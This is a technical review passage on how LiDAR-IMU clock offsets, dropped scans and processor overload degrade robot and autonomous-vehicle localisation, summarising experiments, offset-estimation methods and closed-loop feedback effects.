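If the clocks of a LiDAR and an IMU are out of sync, the software corrects each laser point with motion data from the wrong moment. Researchers can isolate this effect by recording a journey, shifting one sensor's timestamps by a chosen amount and recomputing the path. These are open-loop tests, mostly on recordings from handheld rigs or small robots, so they measure pose error, not collisions.

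### Delayed motion data on a legged robot

Frey and colleagues ran such a test with Boxi, a 7.1 kg sensor box they built for mobile robots. They mounted it on ANYmal, a four-legged robot that an expert steered by remote control over routes of around 300 m. For the timing test, they processed data from a 10 Hz LiDAR and a 100 Hz IMU with a customised version of Direct LiDAR-Inertial Odometry, the system by Chen and colleagues. They added constant delays to the IMU data and measured the absolute and relative error of the resulting path.

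Offsets below 5 ms had a negligible effect. Frey and colleagues attribute this to the IMU's 10 ms reporting interval, which is longer than the offset. In their summary, they more cautiously call the method robust to delays of up to 2 ms. They show the error at each offset only as a graph, so the threshold is the only numerical result.

In a related test of spatial rather than timing errors, Frey and colleagues gave the software a wrong position for the IMU relative to the LiDAR. Errors under 5 mm had little effect, but larger ones eventually stopped the scans from aligning. Angular errors were more harmful, and an error of only 2 degrees made the estimated path diverge. This result is only a rough guide to the effect of a clock offset, because a mounting error is always present, while the rotation error caused by bad timing varies with the car's motion.

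Offsets of a few milliseconds are common even in carefully built equipment. When Frey and colleagues compared four of Boxi's IMUs with a fifth, they found average offsets of 1.2 to 4.0 ms, although all of them were supposed to be synchronised. They suggest that delays inside the sensors cause these offsets. Unsynchronised clocks drift much further apart. According to the same study, a typical consumer-grade clock drifts by 50 parts per million, or about 30 ms in ten minutes. At that rate, two clocks that agree at the start are 5 ms apart after 100 seconds.

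### One offset, two errors

The software uses the IMU data both for motion compensation and for the starting guess in scan matching. A clock offset corrupts both, so the software matches a distorted scan from the wrong starting point.

The size of the error depends on how quickly the motion changes. Suppose the IMU's timestamps are late by d. To find how far the robot turned between times t₁ and t₂, the software adds up the turning that really took place between t₁ − d and t₂ − d. It misses the last d seconds of the interval and includes d seconds from before it began. If the turn rate was ω₁ at the start and ω₂ at the end, then

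heading error ≈ d × (ω₂ − ω₁)

If a car goes from driving straight to turning at 20 degrees per second within one sweep, a 5 ms offset gives a 0.1 degree error, which displaces a point 30 m away by 5 cm. Once the car is turning steadily, ω₁ and ω₂ are equal and the error disappears, but it returns with the opposite sign when the car straightens out.

If the software relied on the IMU alone, the heading errors would cancel over a whole turn. But the scan matcher corrects each error as it occurs, and the estimator may respond to the repeated disagreement between the scans and the IMU by changing its estimate of the IMU's bias. That wrong estimate then remains after the turn.

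Scan matching can also correct small errors, which probably contributes to the tolerance that Frey and colleagues measured. When they swapped a $12,000 IMU for ones costing as little as $5, the absolute error barely changed, and they suspect that scan matching corrected the cheaper sensors' errors. Their 5 ms threshold may not hold for a car, though. A car changes its motion more gradually than a legged robot, which moves slowly but accelerates sharply. The car also relies on more distant points, which a given heading error displaces further.

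### Recovering the offset from the motion

A LiDAR and an IMU on the same rigid frame always turn at the same rate. The IMU measures this rate directly, and software can also calculate it by aligning successive LiDAR scans. If the sensors' clocks disagree, one record of this rate is shifted in time relative to the other, and the size of the shift is the offset between the clocks.

Zhu, Ren and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Real-time LiDAR-inertial Initialization*, turned this idea into an early open-source tool called LI-Init. It estimates the LiDAR's motion without the IMU, since the IMU's timing is still unknown, by assuming constant velocity over short parts of each scan. It then slides one record past the other, multiplies the turn rates that line up and adds the products. The best shift is the one with the largest sum:

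best shift = the d that maximises Σ |ω_IMU(k + d)| × |ω_LiDAR(k)|

Here k indexes the LiDAR measurements. The formula uses only the size of the turn rate, not its direction, so it works even if the IMU's orientation relative to the LiDAR is unknown.

Suppose the LiDAR record shows turn rates of 0, 10, 20, 10 and 0 degrees per second, and the IMU record shows 0, 0, 10, 20 and 10. Multiplying each LiDAR reading by the IMU reading at the same step and adding the products gives 400. Moving the IMU record one step earlier raises the total to 600, so the IMU's timestamps are one step late relative to the LiDAR's.

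This search can only find whole steps, so LI-Init works out the remainder from how quickly the turn rate is changing. If the turn rate is rising by 100 degrees per second every second, and the two records still differ by 2 degrees per second, the remaining offset is 2/100 of a second, or 20 ms. LI-Init fits this remainder, along with the IMU's orientation and bias, to all the measurements at once.

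To test LI-Init, Zhu and colleagues shifted the IMU timestamps by 50, 100 and 500 ms on two LiDARs whose built-in IMUs the manufacturer had already synchronised. The method recovered every shift with a typical error of 1.6 to 3.4 ms, close to the 2 to 5 ms that Boxi's odometry tolerated.

Newer systems update the estimate during operation. *Ultra-Fusion* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the same kind of sliding comparison, then refines the result using accelerations as well as turn rates. The system accepts a new offset only if the sensors have moved enough, the offset fits the data better than an offset of zero, and several recent estimates agree. It then uses the offset to compensate for motion and to pair LiDAR data with IMU data. After repeated agreement, it freezes the value.

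Freezing makes sense if the offset is constant. *PA-LVIO* (2026) makes a similar assumption for its LiDAR, but lets the camera's offset vary because the exposure time changes. Neither approach to LiDAR timing suits a delay that varies from scan to scan, as it can on an overloaded computer. The comparison also gives only the difference between two clocks, so it doesn't reveal which one is wrong or whether both are wrong by the same amount.

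### How much the correction helps

Zhu and colleagues also tested a LiDAR and an IMU that had no common clock. They waved the rig back and forth in a laboratory for 56 seconds and returned it to its starting point, so any distance between the first and last estimated positions was drift. LI-Init used the first 20 seconds to estimate the offset. They then processed the whole recording with FAST-LIO2, a widely used LiDAR-inertial odometry system. Over the 11.4 m path, the drift was 0.246 m with FAST-LIO2's own synchronisation and 0.0102 m with the offset from LI-Init.

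That comparison is between two synchronisation methods rather than between a corrected and an uncorrected system. FAST-LIO2's method treated the time data arrived as the time it was captured. The result comes from one recording with deliberately vigorous motion, which makes the offset more damaging and easier to find.

In *MSC-LIO*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) measured the benefit over much longer distances. Their odometry system estimates the delay between LiDAR and IMU along with the pose. It tracks points on flat surfaces from one scan to the next and calculates each point's apparent velocity. When the estimate of the delay changes, the system shifts each point by that velocity multiplied by the change. The best estimate is the one that makes points on the same wall lie most nearly in a plane.

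Zhang and colleagues tested delay estimation on six handheld recordings totalling 6.8 km, chosen because their delays were relatively large. The delay in their other recordings was under 2 ms. Delay estimation reduced the overall absolute trajectory error from 1.49 m to 0.33 m. The error fell in all six recordings, and in the worst it fell from 2.65 m to 0.45 m. They attribute the added error mainly to motion compensation, because the delay makes the software correct the scan using the wrong poses.

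The effect of a timing fault also depends on the estimator's design. Zhang and colleagues treated the delay as unknown for every system they compared, yet FAST-LIO2 had an error of only 0.38 m on the same recordings. FAST-LIO2 aligns each scan with a map of the whole route, and the recordings often revisit the same places. This suggests that a good map can compensate for much of a timing fault, and that the improvement from 1.49 m to 0.33 m partly reflects how heavily their own system depends on correct timing.

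There is similar evidence from radar. A radar measures how fast objects approach or recede, and software can calculate the vehicle's own velocity from the stationary ones. *Impact of Temporal Delay on Radar-Inertial Odometry* (Štironja, Petrović et al., 2025) compared this velocity with IMU data to estimate the time offset between the two sensors. Although a hardware trigger synchronised the sensors in the recordings, the method found offsets of about 10 to 12 ms. The researchers suspect a lag between the trigger signal and the radar's transmission.

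They then shifted the radar timestamps further in six steps of 2.5 ms, and the estimated offset rose by an average of 2.37 ms per step. A shift of 100 ms took three passes to recover because the method treats the latest acceleration reading as constant over the whole offset. The first pass estimated 66.2 ms. After that correction, the second added 28.1 ms and the third 5.2 ms, for a total of 99.5 ms. *Radar-Inertial Odometry with Online Spatio-Temporal Calibration via Continuous-Time IMU Modeling* (2026) avoids the repeated passes by modelling the motion between IMU readings as a smooth curve. On a recording that already had a large offset, this method estimated 113.6 ms, compared with 118.0 ms for the method of Štironja and colleagues after four passes and 115.5 ms for a third method.

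Štironja and colleagues also corrected the timestamps for three other odometry systems, using the offsets their method found. The average absolute error fell by 26 to 28%. In the recording with the most agile motion, one system's error dropped from 0.437 m to 0.170 m, but in a gentler recording another system's error rose from 0.274 m to 0.278 m.

### Why steady driving reveals little

All of these methods need the car's motion to change. If the car drives straight, both sensors record a constant turn rate of zero, so the two records match equally well at every time shift. The same problem occurs in a steady turn, when both records are flat at a higher value. The software needs a recognisable feature in both records, such as the start of a bend, to align them.

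Acceleration can supply such a feature on a straight road. In the method of Štironja and colleagues, an offset changes the expected radar velocity by

velocity difference = offset × acceleration

If a car brakes at 4 m/s² with an offset of 10 ms, the speeds from the two sensors differ by 0.04 m/s. At constant speed the acceleration is zero, so they match whatever the offset is. The equipment was stationary at the start of the researchers' recordings, and the estimate did not settle until the equipment moved.

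Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2022), in *Observability-Aware Intrinsic and Extrinsic Calibration of LiDAR-IMU Systems*, list straight driving without rotation among the motions that leave some calibration values undetermined, and note that it occurs in autonomous driving. An ordinary least-squares fit would still return numbers for those values, but they would reflect noise. Their method therefore uses the most informative stretches of a recording and updates only the values that the motion can determine. Cars also turn almost entirely about a vertical axis, which can reveal a time offset but leaves the LiDAR's position relative to the IMU partly unknown.

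Tian and colleagues stop updating their estimate of the clock offset during very sharp turns, so their system learns the offset from moderate manoeuvres. When a car enters a tight bend after a long, straight road, its software could therefore lack a reliable estimate when the offset does the most harm.

Steady driving protects motion compensation and the starting guess, but if the error is in the LiDAR's clock, each pose is still off by the car's speed multiplied by the clock offset. A comparison with the IMU can't detect this while the car's speed and direction stay constant.

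### Gaps of one to five seconds

Sometimes scans fail to arrive at all, and the software has to continue on IMU data alone. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Does Online Gravity Estimation Matter?*, tested two versions of FAST-LIO2 under this condition. An accelerometer measures gravity along with the vehicle's acceleration, so the software needs an estimate of gravity's direction to subtract it. One version kept updating that estimate throughout the journey, while the other fixed it after start-up.

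The researchers deleted all LiDAR data for one to five seconds every 20 seconds in one vehicle recording and one handheld recording. The errors below are absolute trajectory errors.

| Recording | Gap every 20 s | Error with gravity estimated throughout | Change in error if gravity is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | None | 6.60 m | −0.8% |
| Vehicle | 1 s | 6.50 m | −0.5% |
| Vehicle | 2 s | 6.27 m | +16.8% |
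| Vehicle | 3 s | 8.42 m | +119.9% |
| Vehicle | 5 s | 13.65 m | +23.8% |
| Handheld | 2 s | 0.519 m | +1.5% |
| Handheld | 3 s | 0.536 m | +7.3% |
| Handheld | 5 s | 4.07 m | +34.5% |

The percentages compare the two designs under the same gaps, not faulty data with clean data. The figure of 119.9% means that, with three-second gaps, the fixed version had more than twice the error of the other, roughly 18.5 m against 8.42 m. The column of errors in metres shows the effect of the gaps themselves. For the vehicle, one- or two-second gaps did not increase the error, while five-second gaps roughly doubled it, from 6.60 m to 13.65 m.

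Part of the reason is that errors grow quickly without scans to correct them. If the estimated direction of gravity is wrong by an angle ε, the software mistakes some of gravity for sideways acceleration. Xu and colleagues give the resulting position error after T seconds as

position error ≈ ½ × g × sin(ε) × T²

where g is 9.8 m/s². An error of 1 degree displaces the estimate by 9 cm after one second and by 2.1 m after five.

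However, this drift does not explain why the two designs differed. Xu and colleagues also ran two copies of the version that estimates gravity, freezing the gravity estimate in one of them partway through. The copies had the same pose, map and gravity estimate at that moment, so they drifted identically during the first gap. They separated only when scans returned, because they corrected the accumulated error differently, and the difference grew over successive gaps. In the vehicle recording, the gaps increased the frozen copy's disadvantage by 4.16 m.

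The fixed version's error was also smaller with five-second gaps than with three-second ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that, depending on the surroundings, scan matching may fully correct some large errors but only partly correct smaller ones, though they did not measure this. Two recordings are too few to establish a safe gap length. The results do show that tests on complete data can miss a weakness, because the two designs' average errors differed by less than 2% across 12 recordings without gaps.

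A missing scan differs from a mistimed one because the scans that do arrive still have correct timestamps. The two faults can have the same consequence if the software rejects mistimed scans. As Xu and colleagues point out, drift continues until the estimator accepts a new scan, so rejecting a scan does not stop the drift.

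## Localisation on an overloaded computer

Localisation software shares a computer with many other programs, and parts of it run late when the processor is busy. The estimated pose can then be wrong even if synchronised clocks give every measurement a correct timestamp, because the clocks don't affect when the computer processes the measurements. Unlike a steady clock offset, this fault comes and goes with the computer's workload.

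In *From Timing Variations to Performance Degradation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested nine SLAM systems, six based on cameras and three on LiDAR. They ran extra work alongside the SLAM software or moved the software to weaker computers, and traced the resulting errors to desynchronisation and execution delay.

### Desynchronisation and execution delay

Their main example is visual-inertial SLAM, which combines camera images with IMU data. The software receives images and IMU readings in separate threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side. It estimates the movement between two images by adding up the IMU readings from that interval, then uses the result as a starting guess for matching the new image to the map. If the IMU thread runs late, the readings for that interval are not yet available, and the software combines the images with motion data from the wrong interval,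 an error called desynchronisation. As in scan matching, a bad starting guess can lead the search to a wrong pose.

Checking timestamps doesn't always catch the fault. *An Empirical Study of Performance Interference*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, describes code from ORB-SLAM, a widely used camera-based system, that accepts any IMU reading timestamped between two images but doesn't check whether readings are missing. With a 200 Hz IMU and a 20 Hz camera, for example, there should be ten readings per interval. If three are missing, the other seven still pass the check. Software that counts each reading as 5 ms of motion would then count 35 ms instead of 50 ms, so in a turn at 20 degrees per second it would calculate a rotation of 0.7 degrees instead of 1 degree.

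With execution delay, the software has the right data but takes too long to process them. If it is still working on one image when the next arrives, it has to skip some images. The images it does process are then further apart and share fewer landmarks, which makes them harder to match.

An overloaded computer also degrades the map. Visual SLAM stores selected images, called keyframes, and regularly refines their poses and the landmark positions together in a calculation called bundle adjustment. When this calculation runs late, the software drops keyframes and the map ends up with fewer landmarks. Li and colleagues point out that a new image match can correct a poor IMU prediction, but a map with fewer landmarks degrades every later estimate.

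### Error under rising processor load

The study measured both effects for visual-inertial SLAM at four levels of processor load. All errors in the table are relative pose errors.

| Processor load | Chance of desynchronisation | Error from desynchronisation | Execution time | Error from delay | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0.2% | 0.005 m | 33 ms | 0.008 m | 0.021 m |
| About 30% | 5.6% | 0.029 m | 44 ms | 0.035 m | 0.094 m |
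| About 60% | 16% | 0.13 m | 62 ms | 0.12 m | 0.28 m |
| About 90% | 19% | 0.22 m | 81 ms | 0.25 m | – |

Between the lowest load and 60% load, execution time less than doubled, but the total error grew thirteenfold. At 60%, the processor still had spare capacity on average, so a moderate load reading does not guarantee good timing. Each total error is also larger than the sum of the two separate errors, which suggests that the faults may make each other worse.

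Li and colleagues do not explain the missing total at 90% load. In their table comparing computers, a dash means the system lost its localisation during the run. The same probably happened here, since a system that has lost its position has no complete path from which to calculate an error.

They also slowed each of ORB-SLAM's main threads separately. Adding a 100% delay to the mapping thread raised the absolute error from 0.08 m to 0.29 m, while the relative error rose only from 0.008 m to 0.012 m. The same proportional delay in the tracking thread did less harm, raising the absolute error from 0.09 m to 0.17 m. Delaying the mapping thread did the most harm because it directly reduces how often the software adds keyframes.

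To isolate the effect of desynchronisation, the researchers shifted the IMU data by up to 20 ms relative to the images. ORB-SLAM was likely to fail once the shift exceeded 5 ms, and they report that heavy load usually causes shifts of more than 50 ms. An additional sensor can therefore harm localisation on a busy computer. When they ran another system, VINS-Fusion, under heavy load with and without its IMU, the paths differed considerably, and the logs showed that mismatched IMU data had caused false matches.

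Single-camera systems were the most vulnerable, because a timing error during start-up can make their scale estimate wrong. Errors were also larger on more curved routes, as expected, because turning increases the error from a mistimed measurement.

### Processing less data to stay on time

Using more data improves accuracy only until the extra work makes the software late. Li and colleagues' method looks for the best compromise while the system runs. It selects the images and IMU readings that are best aligned in time and discards others. It also predicts how much time is available for bundle adjustment and limits the number of keyframes to fit that time. A statistical model, trained on runs with artificial load, predicts the accuracy of each option, and the search takes less than 10 microseconds.

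The researchers tested this on ORB-SLAM. During a temporary overload on a powerful computer, the original software had relative errors of more than 0.3 m, while the adaptive version stayed below 0.1 m. On the weakest computer, a small board with 4 GB of memory, the original lost its position in 6 of 11 drone recordings, and a version the researchers had tuned by hand lost it in 3. The adaptive version completed all 11, with errors between 0.04 and 0.17 m.

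The benefit was less consistent on faster machines. On each of two faster computers, the adaptive version increased the error in one recording from about 0.035 m to about 0.3 m. Discarding data can reduce accuracy, and a computer that can keep up with the data benefits less from discarding it.

### LiDAR systems under load

The same study has much less evidence on LiDAR. Li and colleagues ran the three LiDAR-based systems, Cartographer, LOAM and AMCL, in a simulator and report that the timing problems occurred in all of them. The only LiDAR result they show is a plot of a simulated vehicle's paths with Cartographer at different levels of load, without error figures. They conclude that timing variations are more likely to affect a vehicle in a closed loop, as in this test. Zhao, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Closed-Loop Benchmarking of Stereo Visual-Inertial SLAM Systems*, had already found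 that latency matters when a simulated robot follows a path using camera and IMU estimates.

*GLIO2* (2026) describes a system that combines LiDAR, an IMU and satellite navigation, and normally runs its heaviest calculations on a graphics processor. When the researchers moved these calculations to the main processor of a desktop computer, the average time per scan was 68 ms in one recording and just under 100 ms in another. Both averages fit within the 100 ms between scans, but some scans took 200 to 300 ms, so the software dropped others. Position error rose to 2.61 m and 4.06 m respectively. The researchers attribute this mainly to the dropped scans no longer constraining the position estimate.

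How a program handles its queue determines whether delay builds up or scans are dropped. Suppose it needs 120 ms per scan and a new scan arrives every 100 ms. If it processes every scan in order, each one waits 20 ms longer than the last, and after 50 scans the output is one second further behind. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels another 10 m in that time. If the program always takes the newest scan instead, its data stay reasonably recent, but it drops one scan in six.

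Dropping scans doesn't always cause a large error. *Pelorus* (2026) describes a LiDAR-inertial system that holds at most eight scans between its processing stages and discards new arrivals when a buffer is full. Without a graphics processor, the system skipped scans, but its relative error stayed about the same as on a desktop computer. Other methods in the same comparison skipped scans and lost accuracy when they needed more than 100 ms per scan. A system that limits its backlog and has good IMU data can tolerate some missing scans, much as the vehicle in Xu and colleagues' tests tolerated gaps of one or two seconds.

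Tolerance to delay also has a limit. *FAR-LIO* (Leitenstern, Weinmann and colleagues, 2026) presents LiDAR-inertial odometry for racing cars that reach 250 km/h. In simulation, the researchers added increasing delays to the poses calculated from the LiDAR. The absolute error stayed stable up to a delay of 60 to 100 ms, depending on the recording, then rose sharply as the estimate began to diverge, even though the system compensates for known delays. According to the paper, the longest processing times can far exceed the average, which leaves large delays to correct and causes the software to discard scans. Each plotted point comes from a single run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

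### From sensing to localisation in Autoware

Driving stacks have these faults too. *An Empirical Study of Performance Interference* examined 241 timing problems that developers had reported in open-source robotics projects. Of these, 17 were in Autoware.Auto, a version of Autoware, and 55 were in Apollo, Baidu's driving stack. Most of the problems produced wrong results rather than late commands, because a separate task usually sends the commands and can stay on schedule. A car can therefore receive steering commands that arrive on time but are based on old data.

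*Path Analysis*, published by the Autoware developer TIER IV, traces how long a scan takes to pass through the software, from the LiDAR driver through motion compensation, filtering and scan matching to the Kalman filter's output. The average was 120 ms, 1% of scans took more than 169 ms, and the slowest took 172 ms. Uncorrected, the average delay would put the pose 1.7 m behind a car driving at 50 km/h, and the longest would put it 2.4 m behind, but Autoware's filter allows for these delays.

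The trace also gives a "worst" average of 224 ms. TIER IV's *Response Time* explains that this kind of figure is measured from the last input of the previous cycle, so it includes roughly one extra 100 ms sweep. The extra sweep accounts for an event that happens just after a scan and is not captured until the next one.

A path that takes 120 ms can still keep up with a scan every 100 ms, because one program can filter a new scan while another matches the previous one. Scans accumulate only if a single stage takes longer than the interval between scans. The trace is also not a test of overload. According to Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components*, TIER IV's sample report is based on a 2022 version of the software replaying recorded data, so other versions and computers may give different times.

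The scan matcher is the stage most likely to run late, because it adjusts the pose in repeated steps, up to 30, and the number it needs depends on the shape of the scan and the map. In *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher*, Takano (2026) measured Autoware's matcher on artificial inputs designed to be difficult. With the standard settings, one input needed all 30 steps and took up to 193 ms, almost twice the time available. With altered settings and more extreme inputs, the longest time was 988 ms. When a pose is late, the filter relies more on dead reckoning from speed and IMU data, as it does after a rejected match.

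Takano also sped up the matcher by rewriting it in another programming language. The new version took at most 66 ms to process the input that had taken the original 193 ms. Competing programs raised the original matcher's longest time by at most 7.3%, but the matcher had a processor core to itself in this test. A matcher that has to share its core could slow down much more. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reserving cores for critical tasks as an established precaution.

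Slow matches also occur on real robots. In *Efficient Autonomous Navigation of a Quadruped Robot in Underground Mines* (2026), the same type of matcher took a median of 100 ms on the robot's small computer but occasionally took 1.1 seconds. The robot kept moving normally because the matcher ran separately and only corrected long-term drift. Movement commands relied on a faster odometry system, with a median delay of 176 ms from scan to command.

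There is little public data on how heavily the computers in driverless cars are loaded. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports an average processor load of 57% on a vehicle running Autoware, compared with 4% when idle. That is close to the level at which Li and colleagues found a 16% chance of desynchronisation, but the computers and software differed too much to assume the same error rate. Heavy load can also slow communication between programs. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes a test in which message latency rose steadily under processor stress, probably because of dropped messages.

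### Slow obstacle detection

A driving stack's workload tends to be highest in heavy traffic, when late data are most dangerous. *COLA* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023) found that Apollo's total latency rose with the number of vehicles nearby, averaging 74 ms and reaching 203 ms in the worst case.

In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) identified LiDAR-based obstacle detection as the bottleneck in Apollo. Detection took an average of 116 ms per scan, and longer when there were more obstacles. The software dropped 52.7% of scans on recordings with 20 scans a second, twice Apollo's usual rate. The study concerns detection rather than localisation, but a busy detector can leave less computing time for localisation when both run on the same computer.

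The researchers then modified recorded scans to slow detection, for example by adding copies of vehicles. The added obstacles increased the average latency of CenterPoint, the detection model that Autoware uses, by 11.5 ms. The researchers report a 9% rise in dropped frames, to 16.25% of all frames. They ran the detector outside a driving stack, so no frames were actually dropped. They estimated these figures by applying Apollo's rule, under which the software takes the newest scan and discards any others waiting.

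The effect on trajectory prediction, which forecasts where other road users will go, depended on the model. Changes in the predicted paths were not statistically significant with CenterPoint, but most were significant with PointPillars, the model Apollo uses. With PointPillars, added noise shifted predictions by up to 0.24 m on average and 0.34 m at the end of the path. The changes were fairly small because the estimated losses never exceeded two frames in a row.

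Pham and colleagues found a more serious result in a separate closed-loop test of Autoware in a simulator. The car had to travel 60 m and change lanes, and it originally arrived in 30 seconds. When they added four vehicles to the adjacent lane, the share of frames that took more than 100 ms to process rose from 13.8% to 23%. The car stopped and never changed lanes, even when it was safe to do so.

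The researchers traced this to the tracking software, which deletes an obstacle that has gone undetected for more than a second. When the obstacle reappeared, the software treated it as new and, with no record of its earlier movement, predicted its path poorly. The planner then had to keep revising its route, which added to the load on the computer.

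## A simulated robot with late timestamps

Luo and Suh made a simulated robot's LiDAR timestamps up to 100 ms late and let the robot drive. They studied this as a security problem, but the measurements don't depend on what causes the delay. They also ran the localisation software on recorded data, and comparing the two tests gives some idea of how much worse the effects of a timing error can become when the robot acts on it.

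### The robot and the fault

Luo and Suh simulated a Jackal, a small wheeled research robot, in Gazebo, with ROS as the control software. The Jackal measures 508 by 430 mm and has a top speed of 2 m/s, according to Clearpath Robotics' *Jackal User Manual*, but Luo and Suh limited it to 0.5 m/s in most tests. Its LiDAR scanned every 100 ms.

In each run, every scan received its timestamp a fixed time after capture and reached the rest of the software late by the same amount. The software therefore received old data with timestamps that made them look new. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a filter that treats the arrival time as the capture time miscalculates both the pose and its own uncertainty.

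ROS's *Navigating with Jackal* describes two standard ways for the robot to reach a goal. The robot can estimate its position from odometry and use the LiDAR only to find obstacles, or it can localise itself by matching LiDAR scans to a stored map. Luo and Suh's tests broadly follow these two methods.

### Misplaced walls in a corridor

In the first test, the robot had to drive about 9 m in a straight line between two parallel walls. Its position came from odometry, so the late scans affected only where the software placed the walls. Luo and Suh could not easily measure the placement error for a continuous wall, so they measured how far the robot strayed from the straight line.

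Without added delay, the greatest departure was 0.171 m. With 100 ms of added delay, it was 0.647 m, and the robot swung from side to side. Luo and Suh explain that the software sometimes placed a wall in the middle of the corridor, and the robot steered to avoid it.

The robot's turning might explain this, but its forward movement alone can't. At 0.5 m/s the robot covers 5 cm in 100 ms, and shifting a long straight wall 5 cm along its own length leaves it in the same place. But if the robot is turning at 30 degrees per second, a 100 ms timing error rotates the scan by 3 degrees, which moves a point 5 m ahead sideways by 26 cm. A small steering correction could therefore misplace a wall, and the turn away from that wall could misplace the opposite one. This would fit the swinging path, but Luo and Suh do not report the robot's turn rate, so this is a guess.

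### Localisation on recorded data

For the second set of tests, the robot used AMCL (adaptive Monte Carlo localisation), which estimates its pose in two dimensions. According to the ROS Wiki, AMCL is a particle filter, so it tracks many possible poses at once, between 100 and 5,000 by default. It moves each pose according to the odometry, then favours those where the latest scan best fits a known map.

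By default, AMCL corrects the pose only after the robot has moved 0.2 m or turned 30 degrees. At 0.5 m/s on a straight path, it makes a correction every 0.4 seconds and relies on odometry in between. Any error from a late timestamp therefore stays in the pose until the next correction.

Luo and Suh first recorded fault-free LiDAR and odometry data on a route through several points of the map. They then replayed the recording to AMCL with different delays, as an open-loop test. The maximum error was about 0.2 m without a delay and about 0.4 m with a 100 ms delay.

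Even here, the 0.2 m increase is four times the 5 cm that the robot travels in 100 ms. A maximum reflects only the worst moment of the route, which may well have been a turn.

### The same localiser with the planner running

Luo and Suh then had the robot use AMCL's pose estimates to drive to a destination about 9 m away. With a 30 ms delay, it arrived, and the average pose error was 0.095 m. With a 60 ms delay, it never arrived, and the average error was 1.45 m.

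The table compares these results with speed multiplied by delay, at the robot's maximum speed of 0.5 m/s.

| Test | Delay | Speed × delay | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greatest departure from line | 0 ms | 0 cm | 17.1 cm |
| Corridor, greatest departure from line | 100 ms | 5 cm | 64.7 cm |
| Recorded data, maximum pose error | 0 ms | 0 cm | about 20 cm |
| Recorded data, maximum pose error | 100 ms | 5 cm | about 40 cm |
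| Planner running, average pose error | 30 ms | 1.5 cm | 9.5 cm |
| Planner running, average pose error | 60 ms | 3 cm | 145 cm |

Doubling the delay from 30 to 60 ms made the average error 15 times as large. With the planner running, the average error at 60 ms was more than three times the maximum error on recorded data at 100 ms. The routes differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

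The average error of 1.45 m shows that localisation failed in that run, but it would be wrong to divide it by 60 ms to get an error per millisecond. Once a robot is lost, its average error depends on where it wanders and how long the run continues.

In the corridor, a longer delay of 100 ms had a milder effect. The robot weaved but stayed within 0.65 m of its line, probably because its position estimate did not come from the LiDAR. Errors in the robot's estimated position seem to have done more harm than errors in where it placed the walls.

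### How feedback magnifies an error

Luo and Suh attribute the difference to the feedback between localisation and planning. A simple model shows why the result can change so abruptly. Suppose that each cycle adds a new error d, and that a fraction g of the existing error carries over:

next error = g × current error + d

If g is below 1, the error settles at d / (1 − g). With d = 3 cm, that is 6 cm for g = 0.5 and 30 cm for g = 0.9. If g is 1.1, the error passes 1.7 m after 20 cycles and keeps growing. A longer delay increases d. It may also increase g, because a robot that steers harder to correct its path turns more, and turning makes timing errors larger. A modest increase in delay could then make a stable error grow. Luo and Suh did not measure anything like g, so the model only illustrates how a 30 ms delay could be harmless when a 60 ms delay is not.

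AMCL's settings may also have contributed, but Luo and Suh do not report which ones they used. AMCL can add random poses when scans stop fitting the map, which helps it find a lost robot, but the ROS Wiki lists this feature as off by default. Without it, once all the candidate poses are far from the true one, AMCL may have no good candidate to match to the scans. Autoware's scan matcher can get stuck in a similar way after a large pose error.

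An experiment with no added timing fault gives better evidence for the feedback itself. Joa and Borrelli (2021), in *Monocular Camera Localization for Automated Vehicles Using Image Retrieval*, drove a one-tenth-scale car around an indoor track and estimated its pose with a camera. In the first run, the controller used the true pose from a tracking system while the localisation software ran alongside, and every error was below 0.1 m. When the controller used the estimated pose instead, the errors grew and sometimes surged.

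Joa and Borrelli suspected that steering errors were pointing the camera at views missing from the map, which made the next estimate worse. To test this, they drove the car with deliberate swerves, added the new images to the map and repeated the closed-loop run. The overall error fell and the surges disappeared. This mechanism probably matters less for a LiDAR, since a map of walls works from many angles, but the experiment shows that tests in which the car steers by its true pose can miss a problem that appears once it steers by its own estimate.

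Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared ORB-SLAM with a version modified to produce poses sooner. When a simulated robot steered by its true pose, the two versions had similar average errors, 0.23 m for the original and 0.19 m for the modified version. The robot then tried to follow six routes at 1 m/s using each version's estimates and a high-quality IMU. It completed all six with the modified version, which took about 32 ms per estimate, but only three with the original, which took about 52 ms. The researchers attribute much of the improvement to the shorter delay.

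A short delay alone was not enough for accurate navigation. The fastest system in the comparison took only 9 ms, but it drifted more than the modified ORB-SLAM and made the robot follow its routes much less accurately.

### Cases without a sudden failure

Some vehicles tolerate more delay than Luo and Suh's robot. In *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026) delayed the camera images of a simulated miniature car by up to 300 ms. At 0.15 m/s, the car travels 4.5 cm in 300 ms, further than Luo and Suh's robot travels in 60 ms, yet it never left its route. Its average distance from the path was 2.2 cm without a delay, and it rose to 11 or 12 cm on the worst route, which had two turns in a row.

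One likely reason is that a neural network steers this car directly from the camera image, so there is no pose estimate to lose. A late image leads to a late correction, but the next image still shows where the track is. Couto and colleagues warn that the margin applies only to this low speed, and that they tested a constant delay, whereas the delay on the real car's wireless link varies.

Position error can also grow gradually as delay increases. *Fusion of Visual-Inertial Odometry with LiDAR Relative Localization for Cooperative Guidance* (2023) describes a system that uses LiDAR detections to locate a small drone. In simulation, the position error rose linearly from 0.09 m at an average delay of 0.12 seconds to 2.10 m at 1.91 seconds. That is about 1.1 m for each extra second of delay, roughly the distance a drone flying at around 1 m/s would cover in that time.

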